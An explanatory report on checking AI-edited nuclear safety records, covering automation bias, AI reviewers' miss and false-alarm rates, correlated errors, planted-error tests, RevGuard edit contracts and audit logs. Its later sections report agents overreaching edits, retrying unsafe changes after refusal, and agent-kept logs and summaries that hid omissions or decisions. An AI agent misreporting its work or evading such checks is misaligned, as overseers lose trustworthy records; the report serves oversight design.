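The best measurements come from medicine. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Advice from an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no statistically significant difference. In other medical studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11% of cases.

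On those figures, a tool that gave bad advice in one case in ten would still improve the average diagnosis. That is less reassuring for a safety record, because when the tool is wrong, its users do worse than they would without it.

An experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to document review. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A plant could create the same problem if its software lets reviewers approve an edit in one click but requires them to fill in a written form to reject it.

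Knowing that a text came from AI can also make people more critical. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which evaluators preferred a text labelled as human-written to an identical one labelled as AI-generated. That preference doesn't show that the AI label helped them find errors.

Automation bias seems to be weaker among experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while five of the nine that did recruited online workers who had little stake in the result. An engineer who signs for a setpoint has much more at stake than those workers. Still, experience and good intentions aren't enough to prevent the bias. Stein describes pilots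 who said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, then did so in a simulator.

### Slow reviews of long documents

Nuclear reviewers often have months to reach a decision. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, argues that slow reviews reduce some risks and create others. Reviewers have time to think, they must write down their reasons, and several of them look at the same material. But over months or years they may get used to a reliable tool, let it handle the dense analysis, and lose the skill to do it themselves. Each may also assume that a colleague has checked the output.

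If an agent gets one edit in a hundred wrong and an engineer reviews five edits a week, the engineer will see an error about once every 20 weeks. Every careful check in between will seem like a waste of time.

The evidence for Stein's argument is uneven. One experiment found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag, so a second signature may add less protection than it seems to. The same research found that people made fewer mistakes when they felt personally accountable, but that merely complying with a procedure did not reduce mistakes. Most research on automation bias, however, involves decisions made in seconds or minutes, and Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is limited.

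It is also uncertain how much the extra time helps. The two experiments Stein cites on this point tested how people take risks under time pressure, not how well they check documents. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls the evidence on time pressure and automation bias ambiguous.

One promising remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduced over-reliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For the standby pump, the engineer could work out the new setpoint from the approved change before opening the agent's file. Stein recommends this check only for conclusions that matter to safety, because it takes time.

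*Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out. A link to the page of the calculation that gives 6.2 bar is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph on why 6.2 bar is reasonable.

### AI reviewers of requirements and policies

AI models can also do the reviewing. A plant then needs to know how many errors the model misses and how often it objects to something correct. Three recent studies measured both:

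- Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, asked ten models to find faults in 13 requirements for a robot on the International Space Station.
- Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, planted contradictions in a local government's staff policies.
- *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on small diagrams of arguments.

Only the first used engineering documents.

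| Study | Model | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shefa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% of judgments where there was no fault |
| Shefa and colleagues | GPT-5 | 47% | 24% of judgments where there was no fault |
| Sami and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 76 of 100 | 5 |
| *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* | One AI reviewer | Nearly all | 11 of 112 correct diagrams |

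In the space-station study, three of the researchers judged each requirement on qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness, and agreed on about 30 faults. The percentages are medians over 100 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 typically found about ten of the faults and raised about as many false alarms. It never recognised that a requirement was unnecessary, and it usually missed 89% of the faults in correctness, where a requirement did not accurately reflect the need behind it. (The paper's abstract credits an Anthropic model with finding 47%, but its results give that figure for GPT-5.)

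The same model found between 13% and 50% of the faults depending on the run, so a single clean report from an AI reviewer is weak evidence. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.5 found 30%, fewer than the older GPT-5. Companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers used a simple prompt with no examples. Many of the faults were also matters of judgement about wording, which may be harder to agree on than a wrong setpoint.

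The policy study shows how AI can help with a search too large for people. The policies contained 1,755 clauses, or more than 1.5 million possible pairs. Software first selected pairs that might conflict, and a model then examined each pair along with the five clauses before and after each clause. Without that context, GPT-5.1 found 81 of the planted contradictions, slightly more than with it, but raised 29 false alarms, often because the next clause contained an exception that resolved the apparent conflict.

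The models found 82 to 94% of the contradictions within a single document, but only 55 to 59% of those between two documents. The conflict at the NRU reactor was between two documents, the operating manual and the safety analysis report, which disagreed about the pumps. Simply giving a model a whole document and asking for its contradictions worked badly, because the models found more than 90% of them but raised seven or eight false alarms for each real one.

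Sami and colleagues also found five real contradictions and confirmed them by hand. Three were in a university's regulations and two were in a US defence department personnel manual. Their count of false alarms leaves out some wrong pairings that involved planted clauses, so it is probably a little too low.

The argument diagrams contained only three to ten elements, which may explain why the reviewer found nearly every planted defect. It raised false alarms more often when a diagram included an exception. It sometimes mistook a statement that blocked an argument for one that supported it. For about 6% of the diagrams, it gave different verdicts when asked the same question three times.

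A false-alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, of which ten are wrong, and an AI reviewer catches nine of those but also flags 10% of the correct edits. Engineers will receive nine real warnings and 99 false ones. With eleven false warnings for each real one, they may start to dismiss all the warnings.

A reviewer's detection rate and false-alarm rate can each be misleading on their own. *TVR* (2025) tested whether older models could recognise invalid trace links between requirements for cars. Mistral Large flagged every invalid link but also rejected more than 99% of the valid ones. Claude 2 accepted almost all the valid links but caught fewer than 3% of the invalid ones. The test set contained few invalid links, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

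### Gaps in safety cases

A safety case may be consistent and still overlook a way the system could fail. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to challenge claims from two safety cases, one for a protection system at the Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery. One claim was that the drone had enough charge to finish its mission, and a possible objection was that the battery monitor might be inaccurate.

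The model fully matched more than half of the objections that human analysts had written and entirely missed fewer than 15%. This was a good result for a model that is now very old and had no information about either system beyond the claims. Most of the objections it missed were about unstated assumptions, such as whether the protection system was monitoring the right signal. For the standby pump, the assumption that only one cooler is in service could be just as easy to miss.

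The model also raised five reasonable objections that the analysts had overlooked, including that birds might attack the drone. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, but Gohar and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate.

Counting false alarms in a safety case is difficult because experts disagree about which objections are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 AI-written objections. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 depending on the safety case and the part of the objection. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. An AI reviewer's low score could therefore depend partly on which expert rated its objections.

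In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) also tested AI reviews of safety cases, but they scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which does not show how many faults the models missed. They concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews, partly because some were too generic or contained invented content.

### Errors that two reviewers share

A second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 80% and their misses are unrelated, together they miss

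0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Now suppose that 10% of the errors are invisible to both, perhaps because both reviewers hold the same wrong assumption. To catch 80% overall, each must catch about 89% of the visible errors. The share that both miss is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 11%.

A third reviewer with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 10%. Three fully independent reviewers would miss 0.8%.

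Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

For two reviewers who each miss 20%, a correlation of 0.4 gives 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 10%.

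Correlations of that size are common among AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine models got the same 51 questions wrong, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's measure, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

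*SynthAVE* (2026) similarly reports that 21 AI judges of product data were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel still did better than any single judge, whereas Kohli's panel only matched its best member or did worse.

Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

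In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often discarded it.

All these results come from outside engineering. When models check a plant's records with the source documents available, their mistakes might coincide much less often, because they could look up the answer. But the Idaho and Farley drafts showed that a model may ignore a source document it has received.

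Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues inferred the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one inference method, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites similar evidence from programming, where combining models gave less than half the gain in reliability expected if the models were independent.

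Under the formula, if two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the share that both miss from 10.4% to 8.8%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.4 reduces that share to 4.6%. A plant may therefore gain more from a second reviewer that misses fewer errors than from one whose misses are only less correlated with the first reviewer's.

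People's errors are also correlated, but perhaps less than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This suggests that an engineer and a model might make a better pair of reviewers than two models, but forecasting is very different from checking a procedure. There seems to be no comparable measurement for engineers and AI models reviewing the same plant records.

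AI reviewers can also agree on a false alarm. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents unanimously concluded that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to challenge the others. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Measuring a review process

A plant can test its own reviewers, human or AI, by inserting known errors into a copy of a procedure. Suppose engineers insert 20 errors, and the reviewers find 15 of them, or 75%, along with nine real errors. If the real errors are as easy to find as the inserted ones, the procedure contained about 12 real errors, and the reviewers missed about three.

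That estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The planted errors must resemble the ones an agent makes, including dropped conditions, because a test with only obvious typing mistakes would overstate the reviewers' detection rate. The test should also include some correct edits to measure false alarms, and the plant must keep the planted errors out of live records.

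Stein recommends repeating such tests without telling reviewers which documents contain planted errors. If the detection rate falls over the years, reviewers may be relying too much on the tool. Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert, since they would find something wrong more often than once every 20 weeks.

Another method estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. Two reviewers check a document separately, and someone confirms that the errors they report are real. Say the first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is

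24 × 20 / 16 = 30.

Together they have found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different errors, so about two remain.

This estimate is too low if the document contains errors that neither reviewer can recognise. Five more errors of this kind would leave both lists unchanged, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true total was 35. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. When one concentrates on numbers and the other on the argument, their lists will have little in common even if together they have found nearly every error.

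Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, so it is possible to compare the overlap estimate with the true total. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives

56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102.

The two models found 85 different errors and missed 65, more than 40% of the total. The estimate implied that about 17 remained, so a plant that relied on it would have thought its review was nearly complete.

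The exact counts are uncertain because software matched the models' findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Detection rates also varied widely with the kind of error. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors on average, but only 26% of the errors involving missing context.

The two models together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two separate reviews by Claude. But they did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer.

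### Dividing the work

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents supersede human inspection of code. The case for AI review is strongest where there is too much material for people to read. GPT-5.1 checked 490 possible contradictions in the staff policies in 73 seconds, and fatigue doesn't affect a model. Even a reviewer that misses a quarter of the contradictions is useful if nobody would otherwise have compared the documents.

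The case for letting AI approve a change by itself is much weaker. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that an unsure person will usually say so, while a model may silently approve the change. Its main remedy is to require several agents to agree. But when Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges.

Ordinary software is still better than AI judges at finding what has changed. In DELEGATE-52, AI judges sometimes passed wrong digits that looked plausible, which ordinary software won't do. But an engineer has to judge whether an approved new value is safe.

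A sensible order would be for software to list every change and for an engineer to check the important ones against their sources before seeing an AI review. The AI could then look for contradictions elsewhere in the records. The engineer would investigate anything the AI found, but would still complete every check if it found nothing.

This arrangement saves little time, so managers will probably want to drop some human checks once the AI has a good record. They could test this first by planting errors and comparing how many the full and shortened processes find. The planted errors should include some that the AI is known to miss, because the human check has to catch those.

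## Checks that block a bad edit before it is saved

Software can check edits against a set of rules before a reviewer sees them, and refuse to save any that break one. Chen and colleagues' RevGuard does this for documents. It treats each edit as a transaction, which goes through completely or not at all.

### From request to saved file

RevGuard's rules for an edit take the form of an edit contract with six parts:

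*C* = (*v*, *R*, *W*, *A*, *B*, *P*)

- *v* is the base version, the exact state of the files that the contract applies to.
- *R* and *W* are the read set and the write set, the files the edit reads and the files it writes.
- *A* is the list of allowed files, which must include everything in the write set.
- *B* is the line budget, the largest number of lines that may change.
- *P* is the protected text, a list of exact passages that must survive.

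One language model drafts the contract from the user's request, and a second reviews the draft. Ordinary software then builds the final contract. It checks that the protected passages occur in the files and tries to remove any protection that would block the requested change.

The agent now stages its edit by writing it to a working copy. From this point it can't loosen the contract. In the preview step, software compares the staged edit with the contract and, if the edit passes, calculates an identifier from the base version, the contract and the staged text. The final step, the commit, saves the edit only if the identifier still matches. The commit fails if the agent has altered the staged text since the preview or a colleague has changed the files.

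The line budget guards against a common fault of language models, which is changing more than a fix requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. For one bug that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the repaired program passed its tests. Asking models to keep as much of the original as possible cut the unnecessary changes by about a third on average, so an instruction helps but doesn't replace a limit that software enforces.

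### A contract for the pump's setpoint

Suppose a plant approves raising the standby pump's setpoint from 6.2 to 6.5 bar gauge, and an agent has to update the test procedure. The contract could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base version | Revision 5 of the test procedure |
| Read set | The test procedure and the new setpoint calculation |
| Write set | The test procedure |
| Allowed files | The test procedure |
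| Line budget | Two, counting the old line and its replacement |
| Protected text | "This setpoint applies with one cooler in service." |

If the agent deletes the sentence about the cooler while tidying the page, the preview fails and the procedure stays unchanged. The commit also fails if a colleague has issued revision 6 in the meantime.

But the contract permits the agent to type 5.6 instead of 6.5. That edit touches one allowed file, stays within two lines and doesn't change the protected sentence. Even with a perfect pressure switch, the pressure would then fall to 5.4 bar, less than the cooler needs, before the pump got up to speed.

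The plant could stop this error by adding the exact new line to the contract, since none of RevGuard's six parts includes the new value. The contract would also need to specify which line may change, because a two-line budget doesn't stop the agent from editing the wrong pump's setpoint. Similarly, in one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent had to change a heading but changed the same words in a comment instead, and the preview accepted the edit. If the approved value of 6.5 were itself wrong, no contract would catch the mistake.

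### Tests with planted faults

The first test used 12 editing tasks on two LaTeX document templates. The editing agents ran on two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each task, the researchers prepared a fault, such as removing a protected subsection, that the test software could introduce before the commit.

None of the planted faults reached a saved file in 144 runs. The agents completed the requested edit in 136 of them (94%), at about eight cents a run. In three of the eight failures, GPT-5 mini wrote a citation command incorrectly and the document still compiled, so successful compilation is weak evidence that an edit is right.

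A larger test had 30 tasks, added Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third model, and compared five ways of saving an edit across 900 runs.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without a guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch bound to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract drafted by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

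One whole-file run is missing because the model's provider returned errors on all 31 attempts.

The test software planted the faults counted in the 132 and 120, so these counts are not error rates for AI models. The patching methods had no contract that could reveal the faults. The faults also explain most of the low completion rates, because a document containing one failed the task's checks. Whole-file replacement saved no faults, but it completed tasks so rarely that this is little evidence of its safety.

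The larger test is formally inconclusive. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to draw their main conclusion only if every reviewed contract was set up successfully, and one of the 180 was not. The reviewing model twice specified a passage to protect but included extra escape characters, so the passage did not match the text in the file. RevGuard rejected the contract and never started the agent. This was the safe response, but it left the researchers' condition unmet, so they present the table's figures as descriptive.

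They then repaired the software and ran it on 48 more episodes. The repaired software set up every contract, saved no planted faults and completed 47 tasks. The original mistake did not recur in those runs, so they did not test whether the repair fixes it. The evidence for that comes from replaying the old response.

It is unclear whether the second model is worth having. In the first test, 31 of 48 contracts allowed the intended edit without needless restrictions after its review, up from 24. But agents completed 46 of 48 tasks with or without the review, and in the larger test they completed fewer with it. Agents did no better with contracts the researchers wrote themselves, completing 44 of 48 tasks. A contract that is too strict can block a good edit, and staff who are often blocked will look for a way around the software.

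### Clean merges that contain faults

Many organisations already use Git, a version-control system. When two people change the same file, Git's three-way merge compares both new versions with the version they started from. If the changes don't overlap, Git combines them and the merge is called "clean".

Chen and colleagues ran Git on the same 30 tasks with the same three models. Of 180 runs, 176 reached the merge, and Git merged all of them without a conflict. It still saved 123 planted faults, and the agents completed the task in only 53 runs.

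Git combined the changes correctly in all 36 runs where someone else had changed the files while the agent was working. All 123 faults came from the other 144 runs, where the problem was an unauthorised change or lost text. A clean merge shows that two edits didn't conflict, but Git has no information about what the agent was allowed to change. A plant could use a contract to decide which edits are allowed and Git to combine them.

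### Faults that no contract mentions

RevGuard's tests covered small, local edits to LaTeX files. Word files and engineering drawings don't consist of simple lines of text, so a plant would need another way to measure the size of a change. The models tested were small, and larger ones might complete more tasks or fail in other ways. The first test also had only 12 different tasks, and repeating them doesn't add variety.

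Most of the planted faults were of kinds that a contract can describe, so the zeros in the table are less impressive. Chen and colleagues claim only that RevGuard blocked the faults they tested, not that it checks facts.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on database operations such as deleting a file or granting someone access. The best check looked at specific conditions, such as whether an access request had approval, and it blocked every unsafe change that those conditions covered. The researchers then tried five dangers that the conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval, and the check missed all five in every trial.

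The alternative is to refuse any edit if the record's version has changed, as RevGuard does. This needs no list of dangers, and it stopped three of those five. However, it also blocked 80% of the operations in cases where the intervening change was harmless. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so the percentage would differ elsewhere. For the pump, a version check would stop the setpoint edit even if a colleague had only corrected a spelling mistake. The agent would then have to start again, which seems a minor drawback when the check protects a safety record.

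The software itself has to record the file's version when the agent reads it. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number the model wrote in its request, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions. Some models often wrote the wrong number, which sometimes matched the new version by accident. No unsafe changes got through in the same test when the check used the number the software had recorded.

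The wording of a refusal also matters. The models tried to repeat the unsafe change 48% of the time when the software reported only that the version had changed and showed a possibly outdated copy, but only 1.6% of the time when it named the failed condition and gave the current value. These were small models too, but a clear message takes little effort to provide.

### Editing a document that comes from a database

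A plant might keep its setpoints in an equipment database and generate documents from it. If an agent edits a generated document, software has to carry the change back to the database without changing anything else. In *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007) use the term "lens" for a pair of functions like this, one that generates the document and one that carries edits back.

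The first function, *get*, produces the document from the database record. The second, *putback*, takes the edited document and the old record and produces the new record. It needs the old record because the document usually leaves out some of the fields. If *c* is a record and *a* is a document, a well-behaved lens obeys two laws:

*putback*(*get*(*c*), *c*) = *c*

*get*(*putback*(*a*, *c*)) = *a*

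The first law means saving an unedited document leaves the database unchanged. The second means an edit survives in full when the software regenerates the document.

Suppose the pump's record has three fields: the name "standby pump", the setpoint 6.2 and the calculation number C-17. The document contains the sentence "The standby pump starts at 6.2 bar gauge." An agent changes 6.2 to 6.5 in the sentence. The *putback* function writes 6.5 into the setpoint field and copies C-17 from the old record, because the sentence doesn't include the calculation number. Regenerating the sentence from the updated record gives 6.5, as the second law requires.

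Software that breaks either law can cause silent errors. Suppose the database holds 6.24 and the document shows it as 6.2. If someone opens the document and saves it without editing, the software may write 6.2 into the database, which breaks the first law. Or suppose the agent adds "with one cooler in service" to the sentence, but the database has no field for conditions. If the software drops those words, they will be missing the next time it generates the document, which breaks the second law.

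A lens can obey both laws and still leave a bad record. In the example, the new setpoint of 6.5 is still linked to C-17, the calculation that supported 6.2. The laws ensure that the software transfers the edit faithfully, but someone still has to notice that the trace link is out of date.

Foster and colleagues designed a small programming language in which each expression defines both functions. Any program that passes the language's type checks obeys the laws, so nobody has to test for this on thousands of documents. This is a much stronger guarantee than a language model's score on the round trips in DELEGATE-52. But it applies only to structured data for which somebody has written a lens, which excludes most of the argument in a safety case.

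A lens may also satisfy an optional third law, under which two saves in a row have the same effect as the second one alone. A lens that raises a version number with every change breaks this law. This is desirable for controlled documents, because two changes should leave two revisions in the history.

The second law is hard to satisfy when several documents share a value. Suppose a drawing and a procedure both give the setpoint as 6.2, and an agent changes only the drawing to 6.5. The update also changes the procedure to 6.5, so the result differs from what the agent saved. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)* (2026) develops laws for this situation that require only that the intended part of the edit survives. This keeps the documents consistent, but an edit to one document can alter another that nobody opened.

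### Storing each value once

If a plant forbids edits to generated documents, it doesn't have to copy changes from them back into the source data. Staff and agents edit only the source data, and software rebuilds the documents from it.

*Weaving the Web of Assurance* (Karpati, Gao and Carte, PSAM 18 conference, 2026) proposes a version of this for safety arguments. The source for each argument is a graph, a network of items joined by labelled links. For the pump, one chain of links might run from the hazard (the cooler loses its water) to the property that prevents it (the pressure stays at 5.5 bar or more), then to the requirement, the pressure switch, the test of the switch and the test report. Software follows the links in a fixed order and draws the safety argument as a diagram. When the graph changes, the software redraws the diagram, so nobody has to update it by hand.

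A search of the graph can also list every requirement without evidence, every expired test result, and everything that depends on a changed component. If engineers mark a constraint as impossible to override, the software rejects automatic additions that conflict with it. When one item overrides another, the software keeps the old one and marks it as superseded. PG&E could have used such a history for its 390 psi pressure limit, if someone had recorded the reason.

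Karpati and colleagues have tried the design on examples but report no industrial trial, so its effect on the number of errors is unknown.

*From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, describes a second graph-based design, from Idaho National Laboratory. The values stay in the source documents, and a graph connects related passages, which a language model uses to write the text. Each passage is stored with its document, page and section, and a hash. In a pilot, the system drafted 53 sections of a safety analysis report for a small university research reactor in about 90 minutes.

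The software marked 201 places in the draft where it lacked information, and a scan of the draft found three conflicts between sections. One concerned the reactor's rated power, because a source gave a design limit from before an amendment. The scan compares values as text, so it would also report a conflict between 500 psi and 3.45 MPa, which are the same pressure. Some errors came from using the wrong source. The software had retrieved guidance written for other reactors, so one section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium when the reactor uses low-enriched fuel.

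A language model can introduce errors into a document even when it draws on a single source. Sinha Roy and colleagues connected their drafting tool to a "single source of truth", and the tool still nearly doubled the containment leak rate in its draft. A template that ordinary software fills in is safer for numbers, because the software copies a value such as 6.2 from the database instead of generating it.

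The weakness of storing a value once is that a mistake in it reaches every document. Suppose someone types a setpoint into four documents separately, with a 1% chance of a mistake each time. The chance of at least one wrong copy is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%,

but the other copies will almost always be right, so a reader or a conflict scan can notice the disagreement. If the person types the setpoint once into a database, the chance of a mistake falls to 1%. When it happens, though, all four documents are wrong and they all agree. A technician who checks the procedure against the drawing will find the same wrong number in both.

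The plant needs to compare the database regularly with a record kept outside it, such as the signed setpoint calculation. It could also store the inputs to the calculation and have software work out the setpoint, which would stop an agent from typing 5.2 for 6.2, although a wrong input would still spread. Before accepting any change to the source, the software should list every document that will change, because a one-field edit may otherwise look too small to need a full review.

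### What a change log can prove

If a wrong value gets into the records, a change log can show when it was added and what else the same agent edited around that time. A useful entry would list the old and new values, the file versions before and after, the approved change request, the model and its version, and the person who approved the edit.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of detailed logging under nuclear quality rules. AI agents at Idaho National Laboratory helped build two test cases for TMAP8, a program that models how tritium behaves in fusion reactors. The project's rules called for each saved change to state how much AI had contributed and to link to an explanation of its purpose. The full record of each AI session went into the project's files. A person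 counted as the author of every change, and a different person had to review it.

Because agents sometimes overlooked their written instructions during long sessions, Bhave and colleagues recommend that software attach the session record automatically. They also found that AI-written session summaries left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions, which is a good reason to keep the original records.

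Even with good logs, the agent once left a term out of an equation, repeating an omission in the published paper it was working from. Human review and testing found the mistake. The log could be used to trace the equation to its source, but not to detect the missing term.

A log may not identify who made an edit. Git records a name with each change but does not authenticate it, and a contributor can add any co-author (*Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026). In a mathematics project where language models generated all of the code, Git credited 83.3% of the 2,778 saved changes to human accounts (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, 2026). Developers can remove the labels that AI tools add, so a missing label doesn't show that a person worked without AI (*Agent or Human?*, 2026). A plant can reduce this problem by giving each agent its own login and blocking it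 from staff accounts.

Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. In some logs, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a later alteration breaks the chain. Someone outside the team has to keep a copy of a recent hash, or the team could rebuild the whole chain. Even then, the chain can't reveal an edit that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and false entries planted in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

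The document system should keep its own log of every file it saves, and the plant should compare that log with the agent's. If the document system's log lists four saved files and the agent's lists three, someone has to find out who saved the fourth. It might have been the agent, or a person using the same account.

Approvals need the same separation. If an engineer clicks "approve" in the agent's chat window, the agent's software writes the record, which may not show which version of the file the engineer saw. Zhao and colleagues recommend using a separate system to record the approval with the exact action it covers. For a procedure, that system would record the hash of the finished file. This record can prove that someone used the engineer's account to approve that file at 2.15 pm, but not that the engineer first compared 6.5 with the calculation.
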